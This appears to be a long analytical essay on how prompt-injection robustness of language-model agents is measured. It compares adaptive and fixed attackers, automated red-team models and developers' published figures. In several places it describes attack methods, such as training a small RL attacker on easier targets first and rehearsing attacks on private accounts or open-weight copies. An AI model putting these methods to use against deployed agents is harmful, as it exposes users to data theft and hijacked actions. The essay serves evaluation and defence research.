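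They then ran a control on three scenarios, giving each attacker 15 attempts. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those that could not won none of 36. The sample is small and the models had no working tools, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to chance. At least in those scenarios, feedback mattered much more than the number of attempts.

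Persistent attacks can also take a long time to succeed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a chatbot's instructions contained three secrets and an automated attacker sent it ten messages a round, for more than 20,000 messages across nine configurations. After 25 rounds, all the defences that relied on a model had leaked something, but none had failed completely. When the attacker kept going, the five defences tested individually failed between rounds 39 and 277. Each time, the leaks stayed minor for many rounds and then became critical in a single round, so a tester who stopped early would have had little warning.

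The only kind of defence with no recorded leaks was an output filter, an ordinary program that blocks any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions. It was tested against 15,000 attacks, and in half of them it worked alongside the other defences. Deep and colleagues conclude that application code, rather than the model, should enforce security boundaries.

That conclusion is sensible, but the zero leaks are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The scoring program searched replies for the secrets and for passages from the instructions, and the filter blocks almost exactly the same things. A reply that gave away a secret in altered form could have passed the filter and also gone uncounted. The claim that every defence relying on the model "eventually broke" also needs qualifying. When the team combined all the defences and removed only the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked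 something, but their scores were too low for any of them to have included a secret.

The study also tested direct injection, not indirect. A filter can look for a password that is known in advance, but it has nothing comparable to look for when a hostile web page gets an agent to send an ordinary-looking email. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking defences of this kind.

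### Do real attackers adapt?

The argument against static scores is that they overstate security because real attackers adapt and static tests leave adaptation out. This assumes that adapting makes attacks succeed more often, a premise people seldom state. The control by Jain and colleagues directly supports it. The premise also makes sense because an adaptive attacker can start with the fixed list and go on from there, so with enough attempts it should do at least as well as the list alone.

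The advantage of adaptive attacks over fixed ones varies widely. It was 75 percentage points on GPT-5 Mini and averaged 11.5 on Llama-3.1-8B, so a reader can't correct a score from a fixed attack by adding a standard amount.

Anthropic accepts much of this. In its July card, it cites Nasr and colleagues and warns that fixed datasets can create a false sense of security. But it disputes how closely real attackers resemble the ones in adaptive tests. It calls the conditions of its own tests "deliberately permissive", because the attacker can optimise against the scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and every retry gives someone another chance to notice, so on this view adaptive tests overstate the risk.

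The objection is a good one for an agent that a company builds for its own staff. An outsider can't see the agent's instructions, tools or permissions. If a hostile email fails, the attacker may never find out why, and sending many slight variations is likely to attract attention.

That argument is much weaker for a product that anyone can buy. An attacker who wants to target users of a popular browser agent can buy a subscription, set up a test account and plant attacks on a private web page. Failed attempts there have little consequence for the attacker and don't alert the eventual victims, who see only the finished attack. In Jain and colleagues' replays, two thirds of the attacks succeeded again on the model they came from, which suggests that such an attack would often keep working. The vendor may still detect the test attacks, because they run through its servers and classifiers. If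 the product uses an open-weight model, the attacker can practise on a private copy that no vendor monitors.

An attacker who rehearses an attack still doesn't know what the victim will ask the agent to do, or what else the agent will have read by then. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test around an attacker with these limits, who doesn't know the user's request or which defence is running and learns only how often each attack succeeds. They argue that this is realistic, since a thief who redirects payments can count the ones that arrive.

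Even so, attacks succeeded more often when they adapted to the defence. PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Five of the ten defences in the study had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that agent, and adaptive attacks got through four of them. The exception was Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may call.

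In the study by Nasr and colleagues, where the attacker could also see the filter's confidence score, search succeeded against PIGuard 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The comparison is loose because the models and methods differ, but it fits Anthropic's point that an attacker with less information does worse. It doesn't support treating the static score as the realistic one. For a widely sold product, the risk from a determined attacker is probably closer to the adaptive rate. A static test may be a fair guide to the risk from the many attackers who won't rehearse.

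### When an adaptive attack fails

A robust system will resist an adaptive attack, but a system can also resist one because the attacker was weak. It is therefore easy to mistake a low attack success rate on a test labelled "adaptive" for proof of robustness.

In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) trained models to behave as if an injection were not there. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, this cut the success rate against Google's Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. They then tried PISmith, an adaptive attacker that learns from its successes. Against most combinations of model and defence it never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. They wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and therefore limited their claims to fixed attacks.

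Image recognition researchers have made this mistake before. Ma and colleagues recall that in 2020 researchers broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tested them against adaptive attacks. More recently, Kurakin and colleagues tested a protected Gemini model on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The only adaptive attacker they could find with public code broke 2 of them, while their own broke 6 with just 25 queries to the model per scenario. In another of their tests, a newer Gemini model resisted three weaker attackers every time but a stronger one only 87% of the time.

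An attacker's failures are better evidence of a target's robustness if the same attacker can break other targets. In Nasr and colleagues' study, the search attack broke every scenario on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro but had a 71% success rate against PIGuard, which suggests that the filter stopped some attacks. Dhouib and colleagues had no such baseline for most of their runs. On graphical interfaces, with extended thinking and no safeguards, Shade broke 7 of 14 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and only one against Opus 5. That is good evidence that Opus 5 resists this attacker better than Opus 4.8, but a stronger attacker might still break more of the 14.

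## Newer models against stronger attackers

Model developers usually measure progress by running the same attacker against an old model and a new one. This is the fairest way to compare two models, but attackers also improve, partly because they can use the new models. "Robustness is improving" can therefore mean either that new models resist a fixed attacker better than old ones did, or that each generation does better than the last against the best attackers of its time.

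A fixed attacker can still be adaptive. Shade is a fixed attacker if a tester runs the same version with the same number of attempts against two models. The relevant question here is whether the attacker improves from one year to the next.

### Google DeepMind's test

In a November 2026 study, Kurakin and colleagues measured both trends in one experiment. They had Gemini models write 100 scenarios using 249 invented tools from 53 domains. In each scenario, the agent works on a user's request in one domain while the attacker tries to make it call a tool from an unrelated one. For example, a user asks for a tutoring session, and the booking confirmation contains an injection meant to make the agent log health readings. The attacker can edit only the last tool result the agent reads. An attack succeeds only if, in its next step, the agent calls the tool the attacker wanted with almost exactly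 the intended values.

Kurakin and colleagues made the goals harmless because they wanted to know whether a model ignores instructions from the wrong source, whatever those instructions ask for. They also argue that attackers can combine harmless steps into a harmful attack. A ransomware attack, for example, can consist of listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, each of which is a routine task.

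The attacker is a swarm of 16 agents running on the same model, in eight teams of two. Each agent can try 20 attacks on the target, or 320 per scenario in total. After each attempt, the agent sees a score and the target's response, but usually not the target's private reasoning. The agents share notes and can look up the best attacks others have found. They also start with a list of strategies that worked on an older Gemini model.

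Google DeepMind switched off the Gemini models' classifiers and other outside safeguards, so those results describe the models alone. The test also included three open-weight models. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the defender resisted every attempt. The last column uses the full budget, and the others count only the first 150 attempts.

| Defender | 3.6 Flash attacking | 3.7 Flash attacking | 3.8 Flash attacking | 4 Argon attacking | 4 Argon, 320 attempts |
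|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

### Three ways to read the same table

Each column holds the attacker fixed, and reading down one shows that newer Gemini models are harder to attack, which supports the developers. With Argon attacking, resistance rises from 3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 31% and 34% for the next two Flash models, and then to 87% for Argon. The pattern is much the same whichever model attacks, and it holds at the full budget, where resistance rises from 1% to 66%.

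Each row shows the same defender against different attackers, and the differences within a row support the sceptics. Argon resisted all three Flash attackers in every scenario, but it lost 13 scenarios to a swarm running on Argon itself and lost 34 when that swarm had its full budget.

Resistance fell much more in older models. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted in 82 scenarios when attacked by itself and in 31 when attacked by Argon. The defender was the same in both tests, so a product that still runs on 3.7 Flash becomes less safe when a better attacker comes out, even if its developer changes nothing. A published success rate can become outdated for the same reason.

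The extra attempts also kept producing new successes. The swarm broke Argon in 13 scenarios in the first 150 attempts and in 21 more in the next 170. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, by contrast, most successes probably came early, against the weakest scenarios. The swarm may have kept finding new weaknesses because its agents learned from one another.

The diagonal, where each model attacks itself, comes closest to matching each generation with attackers from the same period. Resistance there is 17%, 82%, 73% and 87%. It improves greatly from 3.6 Flash to 3.7 Flash, with no steady trend after that.

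The diagonal looks better for the defence once we consider how strong each attacker was. The three Flash models were about equally good at attacking. Average resistance across the seven defenders was 42.1% against both 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, 38.7% against 3.8 Flash, and 23.1% against Argon. So only the step from 3.8 Flash to Argon shows what happens when both sides improve a lot at once. When 3.8 Flash attacks itself, resistance is 73%. Replacing only the attacker with Argon cuts resistance to 34%, and replacing only the defender raises it to 100%. Replacing both gives 87%, so the defence gained somewhat more than the attack in that step.

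The diagonal doesn't fully match real conditions, though, because attackers don't have to use the model they are attacking. Someone targeting a product that runs on 3.8 Flash would use the strongest model available, which could be an open-weight one. In a separate analysis by Kurakin and colleagues, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each broke about 3% of scenarios against Argon, while 3.8 Flash broke about 1%. Both open-weight models are among the worst defenders in the table, so attack capability doesn't guarantee robustness.

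### What made Argon a stronger attacker

The strategy list helped weak attackers much more than strong ones. When 3.8 Flash attacked itself, resistance was 91% without the list and 73% with it. When Argon attacked 3.8 Flash, resistance was 35% without the list and 34% with it, apparently because Argon could generate good strategies without it.

Letting the attacker learn from one scenario to the next had a much larger effect. In the main experiment, the strategy list was fixed. When Kurakin and colleagues instead gave Argon, as the attacker, an empty list and let it record whatever worked, 3.8 Flash's resistance fell from 34% to 5%. A persistent real attacker would presumably also record what worked, so the main table may understate what such an attacker could do. Argon's own resistance to attacks by 3.8 Flash fell from 100% to 92% when the attacker could read Argon's private reasoning.

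Kurakin and colleagues noticed that Argon's agents checked one another's results more often, and so converged on promising attacks sooner. They also suggest that models that are better at hacking in general are better at prompt injection, because Argon scored 87.4% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, far above the four other attackers they compared. That link is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from Argon. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, yet the two were about equally good at prompt injection.

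### The limits of the table

With only 100 scenarios, small differences mean little. A result of 82% has a margin of error of about eight points, so the dip from 82% to 73% on the diagonal may be chance. Argon's true failure rate against the Flash attackers could be as high as about 3%, despite its perfect scores. Kurakin and colleagues also report 11% in one table and 17% in another for 3.6 Flash defending against 3.8 Flash, which suggests that repeated runs can differ by several points.

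Argon is also a larger class of model than Flash, Google's lighter and cheaper line, so the jump from 34% to 87% reflects both a newer generation and a larger model. Comparing Argon with an older model of its own class would show how much of the improvement came from the newer generation.

The study includes no Claude or GPT models as attackers or defenders, so it can't confirm or refute Anthropic's claims about Opus 5. A model from another company might find weaknesses in Argon that Argon itself misses.

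The attacks had harmless goals, so the results are harder to apply to theft or sabotage, which a model might recognise as harmful and refuse. Kimi K3's 5% resistance doesn't mean that 95% of attempts at theft would succeed. The agents also ran without the outside safeguards that a finished product may have. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should perhaps not rely only on hardening the model.

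### GPT-Red and its training partners

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning against defenders that were learning at the same time, with the aim of improving both.

In each round of training, the system chooses a task, a defender and an attack goal, such as sending private data to an outside address. GPT-Red may edit one tool result, or a few files that an outsider could plausibly reach. It tries drafts on the defender, sees the response to each and submits a final attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. GPT-Red earns a reward if the final attack works. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so it can't do well just by refusing to work.

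When Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow range of attacks. He and colleagues had run into the same problem when their automated attacker kept repeating two formulas. Training against many defenders pushed the attacker to look for each one's particular weaknesses. In an early run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others.

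Wallace and colleagues also saved copies of the attacker and the defender at several points in a smaller training run and tested them against one another. Later attackers succeeded more often against nearly every defender, and the defenders improved on tests outside their training. During training, the attacker's success rate fell when the defender learned to resist one approach and recovered when the attacker found another. This is direct evidence that both sides can improve at once, but it comes from direct injection, so it is less certain that hostile emails or web pages would show the same pattern.

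The full GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI used about as much computing power on it as on the reinforcement learning for its recent production models. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (July 2026), the system could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI also tested it on scenarios from the public competition behind Gray Swan's benchmark, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

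This reverses the result of the 2025 contest run by Nasr and colleagues, in which people collectively broke every scenario and automated search did not. But part of GPT-Red's lead comes from practising on the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test its drafts. Wallace and colleagues add that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of kinds of attack that it never tries.

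GPT-Red's extra training mattered most on difficult targets. In ten tests of stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 without that training did about as well as GPT-Red on the easier targets but succeeded on fewer of the harder ones.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, after which GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts on the competition scenarios. This figure isn't comparable to the 84% for GPT-5.1, which counts scenarios rather than attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with the next generation, on tests carried over from GPT-5.6. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about eighteenfold.

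These large gains were measured against a fixed attacker. GPT-Red was trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 was then trained using GPT-Red, so the attacker had not adapted to the new model. To measure how well GPT-5.6 resists current attackers, a tester would have to train the attacker again after GPT-5.6 was finished.

### Attackers that never get started

Some older attack methods have become much weaker. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested two of them on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. A gradient method succeeded 24.1% of the time against the small model Qwen3-4B and less than 1% against GPT-5. A search method succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B and 4.7% against GPT-5.

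The gradient results exaggerate the decline. Gradient attacks require access to a model's weights, and GPT-5's aren't public, so Hofer and colleagues developed the attacks on open-weight models and replayed them against GPT-5. They ran the search method directly against both models, so its drop from 45.2% to 4.7% is better evidence that the stronger model is harder to attack.

The 4.7% success rate against GPT-5 depended on the attacker. GPT-5 itself wrote those attacks, which were meant to work across many tasks. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them, the rate fell to 0.4%, so a tester who used only that model would have greatly underestimated the risk. Many scenarios were also vulnerable despite the low average. Across four runs with GPT-5 as the attacker, at least one attack succeeded in 30% of them.

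An attacking model can also fail because its developers trained it to refuse harmful requests. Hofer and colleagues found that this training sometimes stopped their attacker from writing injections. In some cases, the attacker wrote an injection that openly warned the target not to trust what followed. A low success rate may therefore partly reflect the attacking model's safety training.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (September 2026) reported an even more extreme failure by an attacker in *Climbing the Hill*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B to attack GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, the two cheaper models in the GPT-5.6 family. The attacker never succeeded when trained with PISmith or RL-Hammer, two leading methods, even with ten attempts at each of 560 test cases.

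On its face, a result of zero is excellent news for OpenAI, but PISmith may simply have had no successes to learn from, as happened to Dhouib and colleagues. It learns by comparing the successes and failures in a group of attempts at the same scenario. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s and a group contains K independent attempts. The probability that the group contains both a success and a failure is

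1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

When s is almost zero, so is this probability, and the attacker hardly improves, however vulnerable the target might be to a better one.

Yin and colleagues got around this by training the same attacker on easier models first. After training on Luna, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts against Terra, with at least one success in about 11 of 180 training scenarios, which was enough for further training to work. The final attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 45.0% of the test cases against Terra and 93.8% against Luna. Without the training on Luna, the figure for Terra was 1.6%.

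OpenAI's tests had found average success rates for indirect injection of 2.94% against Luna and 3.32% against Terra, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The final attacker in Yin and colleagues' study did much better against the same models, succeeding in 69.6% of single attempts against Luna and 18.3% against Terra. The scenarios differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But we would expect a gap like this if a model had learned to resist one attacker and was then tested against another that had trained on the finished model.

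### Capability is only part of an attacker's strength

The final attacker had only four billion parameters and was far less capable than its targets. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found across more than 600 pairings that stronger models were better at jailbreaking, and that success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Their attackers imitated human red-teamers. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that, for prompt injection at least, specialised training can make up for a large gap in capability, so risk may not depend only on how capable the latest models are.

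The same study includes a small version of Google DeepMind's comparison, using two releases of Meta's Muse Spark. The attacker trained on Terra succeeded within ten attempts in 35.5% of cases against Muse Spark 1.2 and 22.0% against version 1.3. After more training on version 1.2, it succeeded in 82.3% of cases against that version and 73.9% against version 1.3. The attacker did worse against version 1.3 both before and after the extra training, which confirms Meta's claim that this version resists injection better. But the success rate more than doubles, from 35.5% to 73.9%, between the original attacker on version 1.2 and the retrained attacker on version 1.3.

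OpenAI's models show a similar improvement against a fixed attacker. The attacker trained on Terra succeeded in 93.8% of cases against GPT-5.6 Luna and 47.3% against the newer GPT-6 Luna. That attacker had trained directly on GPT-5.6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Luna, so some of the drop may come from that difference in training.

The cost of training an attacker can also protect a model. The same attacker succeeded only 7.3% of the time within ten attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family, but Yin and colleagues couldn't afford to train it further on Sol, so that figure measures an attacker with no training against Sol. In the coding scenarios used for training, its success rate within ten attempts was 16.7% against Sol, compared with the 6.1% from which it had started on Terra. Further training would probably have helped against Sol too, if an attacker could afford it.

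### How to tell whether defence is ahead

To tell whether defence is outpacing attack, evaluators need to test newer models against stronger attackers. Even a steep improvement against a fixed attacker doesn't settle the question, because attacks may have improved over the same period. The same is true when one model's resistance drops against a better attacker, since the next model may resist that attacker better.

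One way to do this is to measure how much computing power a successful attack takes. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compares how much computing power attackers and defenders must add to hold the attack success rate steady. In its experiments, which used simple classification tasks such as detecting spam, attackers could offset a doubling of the defender's computing power by less than doubling their own. Attackers had the advantage at every model size tested, although the trend suggested that defenders might overtake them with larger models and more training. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) uses the computing power needed for a successful jailbreak to show differences between models that success rates alone can miss.

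The clearest evidence that defences against prompt injection were ahead of attacks would be rising resistance over several generations of the same class of model. Each generation would have to face the strongest attackers available, including some that had trained against it after its release, with budgets at least as large as those used against the previous generation. Retesting older models would also help, since companies keep using them after better attackers arrive. If a model's resistance lasted for as long as people were using it, the sceptics' reading of Google DeepMind's rows would be much weaker.

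Some evidence suggests that training against a changing attacker gives lasting protection. *CoDeL* (2026) describes a defender that was trained alongside an evolving attacker and then tested, without further training, against AutoDojo, whose attacks adapt to the defence. The attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time, compared with 18.9% against the best alternative defence. This result is encouraging because the defender had never seen those attacks. But AutoDojo's attacker gets little information about its target, and the team that built the defence reported the result.

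The step from 3.8 Flash to Argon is also promising, since resistance rose from 73% to 87% when attacker and defender both moved to the newer model. But the attacker had only 150 attempts in those tests. With 320 attempts, Argon's resistance was 66%. Kurakin and colleagues give no matching figure for 3.8 Flash, so it is unclear whether the gain would hold against a more persistent attacker.

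## What model developers publish, and why

Most of the success rates in this dispute come from the models' developers. Outsiders can attack a finished product, but a developer can also test a model before release, switch off its safeguards and choose which results to publish. Developers' practices vary so much that OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures ranking the same three models in opposite orders.

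### From one score to a shared test

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic disclosed much more than OpenAI about prompt injection robustness. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on largely the same suite it later used for Opus 5, covering coding, tool use, graphical interfaces and browsing. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI published only a perfect score of 1.000 on attacks that arrive through connectors, which let a model read services such as email and calendars. Buyers could use Anthropic's results to compare the model's robustness across these settings, but they could learn little from a perfect score on one test.

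OpenAI disclosed more in July, when its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave results for two tests, one of connectors and one of search and function calling (in which a model calls a developer's own programs). Both tests hide known attacks in what a tool returns. The second test uses stronger attacks in much the same format.

| Model | Connectors | Search and function calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
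| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.999 | 0.897 |

By GPT-5.4, the connector test no longer distinguished between models. Most of the gain came with GPT-5.2, which, according to Wallace and colleagues, was the first model that OpenAI trained on attacks from forerunners of GPT-Red, its automated attacker. Models still had room to improve on the harder test, where about one attack in eleven worked against Sol, if the score is the share of attacks resisted. Because the score for GPT-5.5 is missing, readers cannot tell how much of the rise from 0.697 to 0.910 came with GPT-5.6.

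On 3 August, OpenAI updated the card with results from GPT-Red, a much more demanding test than replaying known attacks. Three days later, it released new versions of GPT-5.6 for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for those versions, again reported only the connector test. Sol scored 1.000, and the three older versions listed with it scored 0.998 or 1.000. Leaving out GPT-Red matters less because OpenAI's agent products, Codex and ChatGPT Work, kept the July versions. It still matters, though, because a chatbot that can read a user's email also reads text from strangers.

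The card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, is closer to Anthropic's practice. OpenAI dropped both older tests, kept GPT-Red and added Gray Swan's benchmark, which covers coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

The table compares these disclosures with the November technical report from Google DeepMind, which is a research paper and not a release document.

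| | Surfaces | Attempts | Safeguards | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Coding, tool use, graphical interfaces, browsing | 10, 15 or 200 per scenario | Off and on; off for Gray Swan's benchmark | Transferred, automated and written by red-teamers |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Connectors, search, function calling; later, a wider set of agent tasks | Average over all attempts | Off for GPT-Red; not stated for the others | Known attacks, then GPT-Red |
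| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tool use, graphical interfaces | 15 per scenario for Gray Swan's benchmark; an average for GPT-Red | On for Gray Swan's benchmark; not stated for GPT-Red | Transferred attacks and GPT-Red |
| Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini models | Invented tools in 53 domains | Up to 320 per scenario | Off | A swarm that adapts to the target |

Google DeepMind's attacker was much more persistent than the one in Gray Swan's benchmark, but Google DeepMind's main test covered only one kind of setting. Some of the published figures for Meta's Muse Spark come from outside the company. Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Muse Spark 16.5% of the time within fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, the best result for any model not made by Anthropic. Anthropic also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro but warns against comparing that model's result with the others. Readers who want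 to compare all four companies' models on one test therefore have to rely on a card written by Anthropic, one of the four.

Even a detailed card can leave out the figure a user most needs. Anthropic ran its browser test in Claude Cowork, testing each model both with no safeguards and with auto mode. Cowork users always have at least the probes that screen incoming content, and those who haven't turned on auto mode have only the probes. Anthropic left out that configuration because it wanted to compare the bare model with its safest setup. For Opus 5 with thinking, the published rates are 3.70% with no safeguards and zero with auto mode, and The Decoder based its headline on the zero. The rate with probes alone is presumably somewhere in between.

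### A browser series that falls unevenly

The trend in Anthropic's browser results without safeguards depends heavily on which models a reader compares. The attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 environments, none of which Anthropic had used in training. The table lists the models in order of release, all tested with thinking on.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Environments broken |
|---|---|---|
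| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 |

The two latest models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, are far more robust than the two before them, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Within the Opus class, the attack success rate fell by almost nine tenths from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. But the improvement wasn't steady, since Mythos 5 was barely better than Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 did worse than Sonnet 5. Robustness also doesn't follow general capability. Anthropic says Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, yet attacks succeeded about eight times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 5.

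An earlier result makes the series look even less steady. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's figures, attackers broke only one of 148 browser environments against Mythos Preview, an earlier model, without safeguards. That number needs some caution because the notes are inconsistent about another test. Anthropic had also changed the set of environments by July, so the jump from one broken environment to 71 could reflect a harder test, a weaker model or both. On coding and graphical interfaces, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on both, so it must have done worse than Mythos Preview.

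In the same summary, Anthropic highlighted Mythos 5's score on a Gray Swan benchmark as the best yet. That was true, but a reader who read no further would not have expected the model to fail in more than half of the July browser environments.

### One model family, two rankings

GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes. Sol is the flagship, Terra is cheaper, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. The table gives the failure rates from three tests of the family. TechRepublic reported the GPT-Red figures from OpenAI's August addition. The rates in the first column are based on the assumption that OpenAI's July scores are shares of attacks resisted.

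| Model | Known attacks on search and function calling (OpenAI) | GPT-Red, average per attempt (OpenAI) | Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 9.0% | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 5.4% | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 10.3% | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna is the most robust of the three against GPT-Red but the least robust on Gray Swan's benchmark. OpenAI's older test gives a third order, with Terra first.

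Part of the difference comes from how successes are counted. OpenAI divides GPT-Red's successes by total queries to the model, apparently including those GPT-Red uses to test drafts. An attacker that broke every scenario on its 27th query would score 3.7%. Readers therefore can't tell from the average how many scenarios GPT-Red eventually broke, or whether it broke more of them against Sol than against Luna.

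Counting is probably not the whole explanation, though. If attempts are independent and each succeeds 2.94% of the time on average, at least one of fifteen will succeed no more than 36% of the time. Luna's rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was 43.9%, which by the same calculation implies that a single attempt succeeded at least 3.8% of the time. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, so Luna was probably less robust than Sol even on the first attempt.

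The difference in attacks may explain the reversal. Gray Swan's benchmark replays human attacks, whereas OpenAI's test used GPT-Red, whose attacks had been part of GPT-5.6's training. A small model might learn to recognise the patterns in GPT-Red's attacks about as well as a large one does, without learning as thoroughly to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. It would then do about as well as the large model against GPT-Red but worse against other attackers. This is a guess, but it fits the sizes of the gaps. The three models are within a percentage point of each other on OpenAI's test, while Luna's rate is more than twice Sol's on Gray Swan's benchmark.

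The models may also have had different protections, since Anthropic tested the public versions of its rivals' models. Wallace and colleagues say OpenAI's test used no safeguards outside the model. Extra safeguards might help explain the models' order, but not why the rates on Anthropic's test are higher. In the July card, OpenAI says it serves Sol and Terra with new classifiers that watch for sensitive subjects and can stop an answer partway, but it doesn't mention Luna in that sentence. The classifiers are meant to prevent misuse in areas such as cybersecurity, so they might have caught a few of the injected instructions to compromise a system, but they are unlikely to account for most of a gap this wide.

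Gray Swan's benchmark is the better guide to the order of the three models, because the differences are large and none of the models had trained on an attacker built for the test. Yin and colleagues' results with their own trained attacker support the same order, although that attacker was trained against Luna and Terra but not Sol. The choice of test matters a great deal to a company choosing a cheap model to read its customers' email, because OpenAI's August figures suggest that Luna is at least as safe as Sol, while Anthropic's suggest that it is much less safe.

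Anthropic's own results include a reversed ranking, so a reversal isn't by itself a sign that one company has rigged its test. Sonnet 5 was the most robust of the four Anthropic models in the browser test but the least robust on Gray Swan's benchmark, where attackers succeeded against it 5.9% of the time within fifteen attempts. Robustness seems to depend on the type of attack and the surface, so a single ranking can't capture it.

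OpenAI has a still better result for GPT-5.6, which resisted every human attack from Gray Swan's 2025 competition when Wallace and colleagues reran them. (The grader recorded one success, which turned out on inspection to be a mistake.) The perfect score was very little help in predicting how OpenAI's models would do against the next set of attacks. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, which also consists of human attacks but has new scenarios and a wider range of surfaces, the three GPT-5.6 models failed 20.0% to 43.9% of the time within fifteen attempts.

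### Why published trends might flatter

Developers choose which tests to run, which settings to use and which figures to put first in an announcement, and good results win them customers. They can train a model against the kinds of attack they will later test it on, and retire a test whenever they like. Even if every number is correct, a sceptic can expect the published trend to look better than one from an independent tester.

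Developers' choices about what to publish are easiest to see in their headlines. According to The Decoder, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures on direct prompt injection as its best model from four months earlier. Direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, the main danger for agents, succeeded about 3.8% of the time, or roughly 75 times as often. The Decoder pointed out this gap and added that a 3.8% rate lets many attacks through when an attacker makes hundreds or thousands of attempts.

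The Astra launch is similar. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than Sol but gives no figure. The full card reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's attempts, and that attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts 8.5% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. The number of attempts doesn't explain the gap, because fifteen attempts that each succeed 0.21% of the time on average can produce a success at most about 3% of the time, however the successes are distributed. Gray Swan's attacks were more effective against Astra than GPT-Red's, even though Astra had its safeguards on, so a reader who saw only the 99.79% figure would have too favourable a picture.

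Models improved more on their developers' own tests than on a benchmark that several organisations share, in the recent generations for which both kinds of result exist. This pattern would be expected if published trends overstate improvement.

| Step | Developer's own tests | Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red goes from reliable success to under 4% of attempts | 20.8% to 20.0% |
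| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 3.77% to 0.21% of attempts | 27.0% to 8.5% |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, graphical interfaces | 7.14% to 0.54% of attempts | 5.5% to 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, browsing | 31.5% to 3.70% of attempts | 5.5% to 2.0% |

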